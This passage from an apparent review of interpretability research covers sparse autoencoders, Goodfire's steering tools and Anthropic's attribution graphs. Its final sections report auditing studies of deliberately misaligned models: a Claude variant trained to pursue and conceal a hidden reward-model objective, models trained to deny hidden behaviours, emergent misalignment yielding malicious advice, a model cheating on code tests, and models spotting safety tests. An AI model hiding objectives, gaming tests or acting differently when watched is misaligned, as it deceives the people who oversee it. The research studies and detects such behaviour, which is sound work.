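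### Latents that are easier to describe by their effects

Some latents had poor descriptions because the tokens that activated them didn't reveal their function, not because the pipeline was weak. EleutherAI found one in Pythia, a small model, that was active on a mix of function words and punctuation marks in which Llama could find no pattern. The latent made the tokens "her", "she" and "herself" more likely, and when given this list, Llama correctly described it as promoting female pronouns.

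Paulo and colleagues turned this observation into a fifth scoring method, intervention scoring. They increase a latent's activation while the model continues a passage, then measure how much more probable a second model rates the description given the altered text than given the normal text. A large enough increase makes any latent easy to describe, because the model ends up repeating a few tokens. They therefore adjust each increase until it changes the model's predictions by a set amount, and compare latents only when that amount is the same.

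At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained latents scored higher than both the latents of a random dictionary and the same trained latents with shuffled descriptions. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One of them made the model write words related to reputation, but there was no simple description of what activated it. A poor score on the usual tests is therefore not enough to dismiss a latent as meaningless. In early layers, nearly all latents had low intervention scores, which fits the later finding by Arad and colleagues that latents that mainly affect the output are concentrated in the last third of the model.

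### Goodfire's choice of chat data

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024) introduced a chat interface to Llama 3 8B in which users could see which latents influenced an answer and turn them up or down. Its dictionary covered the residual stream at layer 19 of the instruction-tuned model. Goodfire kept the older ReLU rule with an L1 penalty, following Anthropic's April notes, because it had seen latents that were active very often in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries and did not want to delay the release to investigate them.

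Goodfire's most useful finding was that latents from dictionaries trained on chat data worked better in a chat application than those from dictionaries trained on web text, though the latter were also interesting. Its training data was LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. Goodfire's explanation was that many of the latents that shape an answer, such as one for replying in a certain style, are active on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, which web text lacks. The Fudan and Google DeepMind teams had reported that dictionaries for base models transfer well to chat models. The two findings are compatible because those teams measured reconstruction, while Goodfire looked at the effects of changing latents, and a dictionary can reproduce nearly all of an activation but still lack the latent that a user wants to adjust.

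Mixing conversations with other text did not help either. It produced more varied latents, but more of them were dead or very rare, and they seemed less suitable for steering even when they were easy to interpret. Goodfire guessed that a latent becomes interpretable before it becomes good for steering, so spreading the same amount of training over more topics leaves many latents undertrained. This was an impression from using the dictionaries, not a measured result.

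### Steering with Goodfire's dictionaries

Goodfire's interface changed a latent's value and left the reconstruction error in place, as Anthropic had. It limited the value to between the latent's highest observed activation and the negative of that, whereas Anthropic had often needed several times the maximum. To suggest latents for users to change, Goodfire estimated how much each one contributed to the score of the word the model had just written, minus the average score of all words. Subtracting the average avoids suggesting latents that raise the score of every word.

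Users could steer reliably with some latents, but others that looked almost the same had little or no effect. Goodfire suspected that cross-layer superposition was the cause. If Llama writes part of a feature after layer 19, changing the latent at layer 19 doesn't affect that part. The company also found "echo" latents, which activate on similar text. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent them, because two latents active at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. Turning up a single echo latent was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often meant turning down several.

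In December 2024 Goodfire opened Ember, a hosted service that let developers use the latents of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B in their own programs. Goodfire named the Japanese internet company Rakuten and the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the first users. Ember could choose latents and their strengths automatically from a short description of the desired behaviour. In one demonstration, it strengthened the model's refusal latent when it detected signs of a jailbreak, and Goodfire reported that this made the model much harder to jailbreak. In another, a decision tree using three latents ("partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion") classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. Goodfire suggested that such classifiers might be faster and less expensive than prompting a model, but it did not report another method's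 accuracy on the same task, and later work by Kantamneni and colleagues gives little reason to expect latents to do better.

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, published the same month, contains a more informative experiment. The company asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a latent for talking like a pirate, and had Claude rate from 0 to 100 whether each answer was coherent and sounded like a pirate:

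| Strength | What happened to the answer |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| 0.5 | Full pirate style |
| 0.6 | Most facts still correct, but the galaxy's size wrong |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, with distances converted to nautical units |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong, and still a high rating |

Claude was not asked to check facts. AxBench's judge rated answers for the concept, the instruction and fluency, so it could also have missed damage to factual recall, and a good steering score there does not mean that the model still recalled facts correctly. Goodfire did not know how steering harms factual recall.

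The company also found that steering worked better with narrower, sparser dictionaries in the middle of the model, but it thought classification probably needs wider dictionaries nearer the beginning or end.

### Open weights and missing latents

On 10 January 2025 Goodfire released the weights of both dictionaries. One covers layer 19 of the 8B model, with an L0 of 91, and the other covers layer 50 of the 70B model, with an L0 of 121 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). The 70B dictionary gave outside researchers a dictionary for a model much larger than any in Gemma Scope.

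Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents from the 8B dictionary and 3.5% from the 70B one before release. These figures include dead latents, so they do not show how many it removed for being harmful. Most of the harmful ones related to graphic descriptions of crimes, which come up in the chat data. Safety researchers could request them by email. This is awkward for a safety tool, because the download lacks the latents most relevant to auditing a model for violent or criminal content.

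Goodfire later trained two dictionaries for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, one on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that steering R1's reasoning worked only after the model had written its usual opening, "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". When the researchers steered too strongly with some latents, R1 first returned to its normal behaviour and then became incoherent. Goodfire had not seen either effect in ordinary models and had not yet studied them systematically. Few outsiders can run a model of this size, so the company also published a database of the passages that most strongly activate each latent.

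### A university, a non-profit and a company

The Fudan team wanted to give other academics something to build on, so it covered every layer and site at the same two widths, even though most of the 256 dictionaries will interest only a few people. It also published its training and visualisation code, and advised readers that a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, is enough for this kind of work. Its release is the only one of the three that can support a circuit analysis across all of Llama's layers.

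EleutherAI focused more on the method than on any particular dictionary. Its pipeline works on other groups' dictionaries as well as its own, and the group has published descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the work, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing. EleutherAI released its widest Llama dictionaries under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use.

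Goodfire needed dictionaries that let customers steer a model by adjusting its latents, and training on one layer and a single collection of chats was enough for that. It said it published the weights to speed up research, but it kept the descriptions of the latents in Ember's software, and the model card for *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* directs readers there.

By February 2026 the company had deprecated the demo interface and the API for its dictionaries, and by summer 2026 it was advertising Silico, a platform for designing and correcting models during their development. The dictionary weights stayed available for download. Neuronpedia had added the 70B dictionary to its site in autumn 2025, citing "popular demand", which made Llama 3.3 70B the largest model it supported.

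## Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025: a dictionary spanning all layers

On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two papers about a single dictionary that covers every layer of a model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small production model that Anthropic had released the previous October.

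The dictionaries for Sonnet and GPT-4 each cover a single layer, so they cannot show how one latent leads to another, which was the gap in the Kobe Bryant example. SAEs at every layer, like Gemma Scope's, don't fully solve this, because an MLP sits between one layer's latents and the next layer's. Its neurons respond nonlinearly, so the effect of one latent on another depends on what else is active. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the MLP, so Anthropic started from them.

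### One latent, many layers

A drawback of training a separate transcoder for each layer is that latents in different layers repeat the same information. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and the model rescales the stream before each block reads it. Information from early layers therefore fades unless later layers write it again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in which every latent was about Copenhagen.

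A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one latent replace such a chain. Every latent belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream there, but it has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of each later one. A latent in layer 3 of an 18-layer model has 16 such directions. For one token, with x_ℓ for the residual stream that the latents read at layer ℓ:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

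ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here a_ℓ lists the activations of layer ℓ's latents, E_ℓ is their encoder, and D_{1→ℓ} holds the directions in which layer 1's latents write to layer ℓ. The reconstruction ŷ_ℓ of the MLP's output at layer ℓ is thus a sum over the latents of that layer and all earlier ones. Training minimises the squared error of these reconstructions, added up over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

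λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of all of latent i's directions joined into one vector and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent incurs hardly more penalty than a moderately active one. Templeton and colleagues had found that a tanh penalty made Sonnet's latents less interpretable. Ameisen and colleagues combined it with JumpReLU and found that the pair did modestly better than the alternatives on error and sparsity.

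One latent that writes to seven layers usually incurs a smaller penalty than seven latents that each write to one layer, so training favours the single latent. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT represented the whole chain with latents in layer 1. On a similar capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a much larger decoder than a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. In a model with L layers, it has roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours.

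### Size and fidelity

Anthropic trained CLTs on Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. These are the largest for each:

| Measure | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Share of variance unexplained, averaged over layers | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Same most likely next token after replacing every MLP | 50% | not reported |

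Haiku's training text included fine-tuning data as well as pretraining data, whereas Sonnet's dictionaries had seen no assistant dialogue.

The last row is the hardest test. The CLT replaces every MLP in the model, so errors in early layers distort the inputs to later latents, whereas Gemma Scope's evaluations spliced in one dictionary at a time. The test also excludes easy tokens by counting only those that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence. Matching half of the remaining tokens is an achievement, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the 18-layer model is relatively small. Haiku's reconstruction error is almost twice as high, so the figure doesn't apply to Haiku.

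### The graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues call a model with all its MLPs swapped for the CLT a replacement model. One that goes wrong on half of the harder tokens is too rough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt they build a corrected version, the local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each token takes from each earlier one) and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
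2. At every layer and token, they subtract the CLT's reconstruction from the MLP's real output and keep the difference as an error term.
3. They run the latents in place of the MLPs, with the recorded patterns and factors held fixed and the error terms added back.

The result reproduces the original output exactly, but this would be true with any dictionary, because a worse one only leaves larger error terms. The match is therefore not evidence that the latents follow the same steps as the model.

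Fixing these quantities does make all direct effects between latents linear, and the attribution graph is a map of them. Its nodes are the active latents at each token, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t has the strength

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s, and w adds up every route by which the directions of s reach the encoder row of t, through the residual stream or the fixed attention. A latent's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a latent that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from a Texas latent, 0.8 from a latent for naming capitals and −0.3 from an error term. Its pre-activation is 1.7, and the graph accounts for all of it, though nobody can interpret the −0.3.

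Dunefsky and colleagues had built similar graphs from per-layer transcoders. Anthropic added the error nodes, a new way of pruning and an interactive viewer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers drop the signs, scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and call the resulting matrix A. The total influence of one node on another, along paths of any length, is then

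B = A + A² + A³ + …

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so a person groups latents with similar roles into supernodes by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku continues with "Austin" at 98% probability. It might first identify Texas as the state and then Austin as its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

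The graph contains both a path through Texas and a direct path. In the first, latents for Dallas and, to a lesser extent, the word "state" activate a group of latents about Texas, none of which is specific to a city. Latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. Together, the two groups raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through latents that promote that one word. The direct path is an edge from the Dallas latents to the "Austin" latents.

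The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand. When they clamped the Dallas latents to −2 times their original values, the Texas and "Austin" latents became less active, while the general capital latents stayed mostly active. Haiku then gave the highest probabilities to other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When they instead suppressed the group that promotes capitals, Haiku predicted words that were not capitals.

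In the most telling test, they replaced the Texas step. They took the latents that stood for California in a matching prompt about Oakland, switched them on in the Dallas prompt, and clamped the Texas latents to −2 times their values. They repeated this with four other places, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the results:

| Latents added | Prompt they came from | Strength | Haiku's new answer |
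|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain these answers. Haiku must have a step that takes a place and finds its capital, and the Texas latents feed into that step. The test doesn't show how much of the original 98% came through Texas and how much through the direct edge, because clamping the Texas latents below zero removes their support for "Austin" and also pushes against it. Places outside the United States needed four times the strength, perhaps because their latents fit less naturally into a circuit about states.

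Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention held fixed, an intervention is almost certain to confirm the graph's direct edges. The informative results are the indirect effects further down the path and the model's final answer.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it ended the second with "a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers seem to have found this their least expected result, as they had guessed that Haiku would improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents on the line break changed the last word and the words leading up to it, and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

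According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tests the result on open models, Lindsey and colleagues also injected a planned word into 25 random poems, and Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of them. But they found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the dictionary lacks latents for some of the words or Haiku doesn't always plan.

Planning rhymes in advance may be particular to certain models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and *Circuit Tracing* lead author Ameisen tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on 985 opening lines of couplets on 43 topics. Larger Qwen-3 models planned more successfully in other tasks, but they planned little when completing couplets, even though they often rhymed correctly.

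### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what Haiku does. A trained researcher usually needed one or two hours to understand the overall picture. The team had not scaled the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and each graph explains only one output token, so answers with several paragraphs of reasoning are hard to study.

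Holding the attention patterns fixed causes some of the worst failures. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku answers "(B)", the option for 1945. The graph traces this answer to a latent active on text that follows "(B)", which doesn't show how Haiku knew that B was right. Attention picks out the correct option, and the graph doesn't explain that step. The researchers found by hand three latents that seem to mark correct answers, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

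Unexplained error is a second reason that attribution graphs can fail to explain a behavior. In one test, a user asked for a password-stealing program in scrambled spelling. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive latents, although their inactivity can matter. In Haiku, latents for being unable to answer are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found this only by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

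Feature splitting makes the latents too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries made the latents even narrower, so the researchers needed supernodes.

"Circuit Tracing" also reports how well its graphs predict the effects of interventions. On the 18-layer model, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent, averaged over 20 prompts. A broader test applied the same perturbations to the original model and the local replacement model. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the agreement decayed over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so reconstruction error is an even weaker guide to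 the quality of circuits than to the quality of single latents.

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that examining a model with these tools and finding no problem would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because the method could easily have missed a problem. They called the method a stepping stone and did not expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best tool in the long run.

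### Do the graphs show the model's own steps?

The most serious criticism of CLTs concerns the property that makes their graphs short. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a small network that computes logical functions in known steps. The CLT trained on it could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model computes an intermediate result in layer 1 and uses it in layer 2. Describing both steps takes latents in both layers, but layer 1's latents can also write an answer directly into layer 2's output, and the penalty falls if this leaves fewer latents active. An earlier version on LessWrong, from a one-week project, describes preliminary evidence from real language models, where CLTs and per-layer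 transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

Readers of the post discussed whether tests on unfamiliar inputs could settle the question, since a dictionary that only reproduces the answers should fail on them. Georg Lange, defending the critique, thought such tests might be worth running on real models but would not be enough. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and testing their answers won't show which method each uses.

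Ameisen and colleagues had conceded a similar point in the original paper. On the Copenhagen prompt, per-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, which the CLT graph did not show. They defended the shorter graph partly on practical grounds, arguing that it is easier to read and less likely to break off because a latent is missing.

The criticism does little to weaken the Dallas example, because a bias towards skipping steps would be more likely to hide a Texas step than to invent one. The swaps also changed Haiku's real answers, which is further evidence for the step. The direct edge from Dallas to "Austin" is more doubtful, because the bias could produce such an edge. For the same reason, a graph with no intermediate step is poor evidence that the model took none.

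Another problem is that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues observe in a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. On the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit, which relies on latents for particular pairs of endings, such as 6 and 9. Suppressing the latents for the 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, so these paths do affect its answers. But other work had found that models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, and the graphs don't recover that structure. They may accurately record individual sums without containing the general rule. The review compares them to execution traces, the logs of a single run of a program.

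### Reproducing the method on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Haiku experiments, because neither the model's weights nor the dictionary's are public. The method still spread quickly. On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that participants in its fellowship programme had built with Decode Research, and announced it in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. The library computes a graph, displays it in the same viewer as Anthropic's papers, and lets users test it by changing latents. At first it relied on per-layer transcoders, including Gemma Scope's for Gemma 2 2B, and later it also supported CLTs. By the time of the joint review, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

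Gemma 2 2B gave a similar graph on a Dallas prompt, with latents for Texas leading to latents for "Austin" and a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. Other studies found new mechanisms. In a small Llama model, some latents track where a clause ends, and changing them altered how the model continued ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 to study how it completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. It found latents that promote larger numbers, but also one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The review describes the behaviours found in these small models as often less exciting than Haiku's, and reports that error nodes often blocked the important paths.

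The groups also checked Anthropic's choice of architecture. On GPT-2, CLTs generally gave more complete graphs than per-layer transcoders with about the same number of parameters, though the per-layer versions were not dramatically worse. Per-layer transcoders also take fewer computing resources to train, which matters to smaller groups. Storing activations from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, and training a CLT means holding the decoders for all layers in memory at once. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) accordingly uses per-layer transcoders to extend the method to models that also process images. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training CLTs at scale, and Google DeepMind included CLTs in Gemma Scope 2.

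Reading the graphs remains slow. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to form and label supernodes with less human work. Ameisen and colleagues had found no automatic method good enough for this step.

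## Dictionaries in studies of misaligned behaviour at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's attribution graphs mostly explained how Haiku reaches ordinary answers, such as the capital of Texas. From 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also used dictionaries to investigate misaligned models, which act against the intentions of the people who build or use them. Templeton and colleagues had found safety-related latents in Sonnet, which suggested this use, but they had looked for topics they already had in mind, whereas an auditor usually doesn't know beforehand what the problem is.

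### The auditing exercise

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to find it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained. The model first learned from documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The teams therefore had to find the common cause of these habits, which was the model's tendency to do whatever it had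 learned that reward models score highly.

Three of the four teams succeeded, using SAE latents, searches of the training data and prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. A single exercise with four teams can't show how much the latents contributed, and the teams can't repeat it with different tools once they know the answer.

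Anthropic got round this by replacing the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, were key to finding the objective.

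The dictionary's contribution depended on its training text. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. They worried that latents might amount to a complicated way of searching the training data. The dependence on training text fits Templeton and colleagues' finding on Sonnet that a concept rarely got its own latent unless it was common enough in text. A developer auditing its own model can include the relevant documents only if it already has them, and then it can also search them directly.

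The 2026 study reran the audit with a dictionary trained only on general text. Its latents did not reliably raise the agents' success rate, whether or not the agents could also search the training data. The latents revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that linked them.

A single hidden objective is a narrow test, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to show each behaviour, and trained all the models not to admit it when asked directly. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools used a second model to write varied prompts for the target, and raised this above 50%. SAEs gave only limited help.

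One exception was a model that subtly argued against AI regulation. In some versions, the chat-only agent never detected this behaviour. With the SAE tool, the agent received a list of the latents most active over 50 generic prompts, which included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". It guessed the behaviour from the list and confirmed it by asking the model about AI policy.

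In other cases, the agents often failed to use helpful evidence. They tended to call a tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation, and they had trouble telling which latents in a long list mattered. The modest results are therefore partly due to how the agents used the dictionary, and a skilled person might do better with the same latents.

### GPT-4o and the toxic persona

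OpenAI used a dictionary to look for the cause of a known behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on wrong car advice that, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers measured misalignment as the share of answers to 44 open-ended questions that a GPT-4o grader judged clearly malicious or unethical.

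The GPT-4o dictionary has 2.1 million latents, about an eighth as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary. It decomposes the residual stream at the model's middle layer and uses TopK with k = 64. The researchers trained it on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, more than three times as many as for GPT-4, in contexts of 1,024 tokens instead of 64. They used the base model because they suspected that the features responsible for the misaligned behaviour had formed before any fine-tuning.

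They then looked for the latents behind the change in behaviour:

1. They ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions and computed how much each latent's average activation had risen.
2. They ranked the latents by this rise, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these by adding the latent's direction at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector.
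4. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

This left ten latents that could make GPT-4o misaligned and, with the direction subtracted, make the misaligned models behave better. The researchers numbered latents by their rank in step 2. They also repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset in place of the 44 questions, to see what an auditor who had not yet noticed the misbehaviour would find. The table shows six of the ten:

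| Latent | Text that activates it | Rank from the 44 questions | Rank from the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless schemes | 89 | 73 |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fictional dialogue | 55 | 47 |
| Understatement | Fiction that plays down serious matters | 249 | 322 |
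| "What not to do" | Sarcastic opposites of common sense | 340 | 795 |

The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including captured German airmen joking about attacks on civilians. In chat logs, it responds to jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without morals. Its highest activation in a prompt separated these persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93. Steering GPT-4o with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character.

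Another experiment suggests why training on bad car advice would strengthen such a latent. Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent lowered the model's prediction loss on all the wrong-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones. Training on wrong advice can therefore reduce the loss by making the model more like this character, which also gives the model the character's other traits.

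Steering almost completely removed the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code but not of the one trained on bad legal information. OpenAI acknowledged that steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes left answers incoherent or cut off. Without steering, fine-tuning the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misalignment.

### The latent as an early warning

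The latent may be more useful for detecting misalignment than for correcting it. Among the models trained on synthetic data, the increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. Its activation also rose when only 5% of a fine-tuning dataset was bad, whereas the misalignment score rose above zero only once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad.

OpenAI's researchers also trained a GPT-4o model to cheat on the tests that check its code. The model scored zero for misalignment, but the toxic persona latent was more active in it than in a comparison model, and it was more deceptive in other evaluations. This suggests that a latent found by studying one kind of misbehaviour can help detect another.

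However, some models fine-tuned on human-written text gave misaligned answers with little activity in the toxic persona latent. The researchers thought this was a different effect, because these answers were less malicious and appeared alongside incoherent ones.

They also acknowledged that this was a fairly easy case for an audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it with a fixed set of questions, and were comparing models before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning. The second ranking in the table addresses only the first advantage. The four latents that best controlled misalignment stayed in the top 100, but two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000. An auditor would still have to read and test the candidates without knowing which behaviour to measure.

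Without using a dictionary, Anna Soligo and colleagues also found a direction that could cause or reduce misalignment. They subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on its good answers from those on its bad ones. The dictionary had the advantage of splitting the change into latents with different effects. For example, the toxic persona latent caused more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent could cause factual errors. OpenAI's researchers reported making faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods, though they did not measure the difference.

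Work outside OpenAI has also supported the persona account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used SAEs to compare four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning. Steering single latents raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and reduced it almost to normal in misaligned ones. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

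### From changed latents to causes

Comparing latents' activity before and after fine-tuning requires two versions of the model, and a latent can become more active without causing the misbehaviour. In December 2025, OpenAI published two follow-ups on these weaknesses.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activation fell most in misaligned models. One of them, a latent for explanatory, instructional text, is strongly active where ChatGPT begins its answers. Turning this latent up reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Turning down the latents that had fallen most did little to make a normal model misaligned, whereas steering the toxic persona latent could both cause and reduce misalignment. OpenAI concluded that training on bad advice strengthens the misaligned personas and also weakens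 the default assistant, which otherwise protects against them.

The other follow-up asked which latents had contributed to a particular answer. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a single model answers the same prompts several times, sometimes well and sometimes badly. For each latent and each token of the prompt, the method estimates how much less likely the answer would be without the latent's direction:

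δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. If g · d is −0.5 and (a − ā) · d is 2, then δ is 1, so returning the activation to its average along that direction would raise the loss by about 1. Averaging δ over the prompt for each answer, then subtracting the good answer's average from the bad answer's, removes much of what the two answers share. The formula does not use the SAE's encoder, so the dictionary serves only as a list of about two million directions to test.

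The researchers applied this to 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health information, and to 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation. The same latent ranked first both times. It is active on heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than steering with any other latent they tested. The toxic persona latent was not the strongest this time, so which latent is strongest seems to depend on the model and the selection method.

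### Assessments before release

Anthropic has also used latents to assess new models, and reports the results in the system card that accompanies each release. One concern is that a model may recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in normal use.

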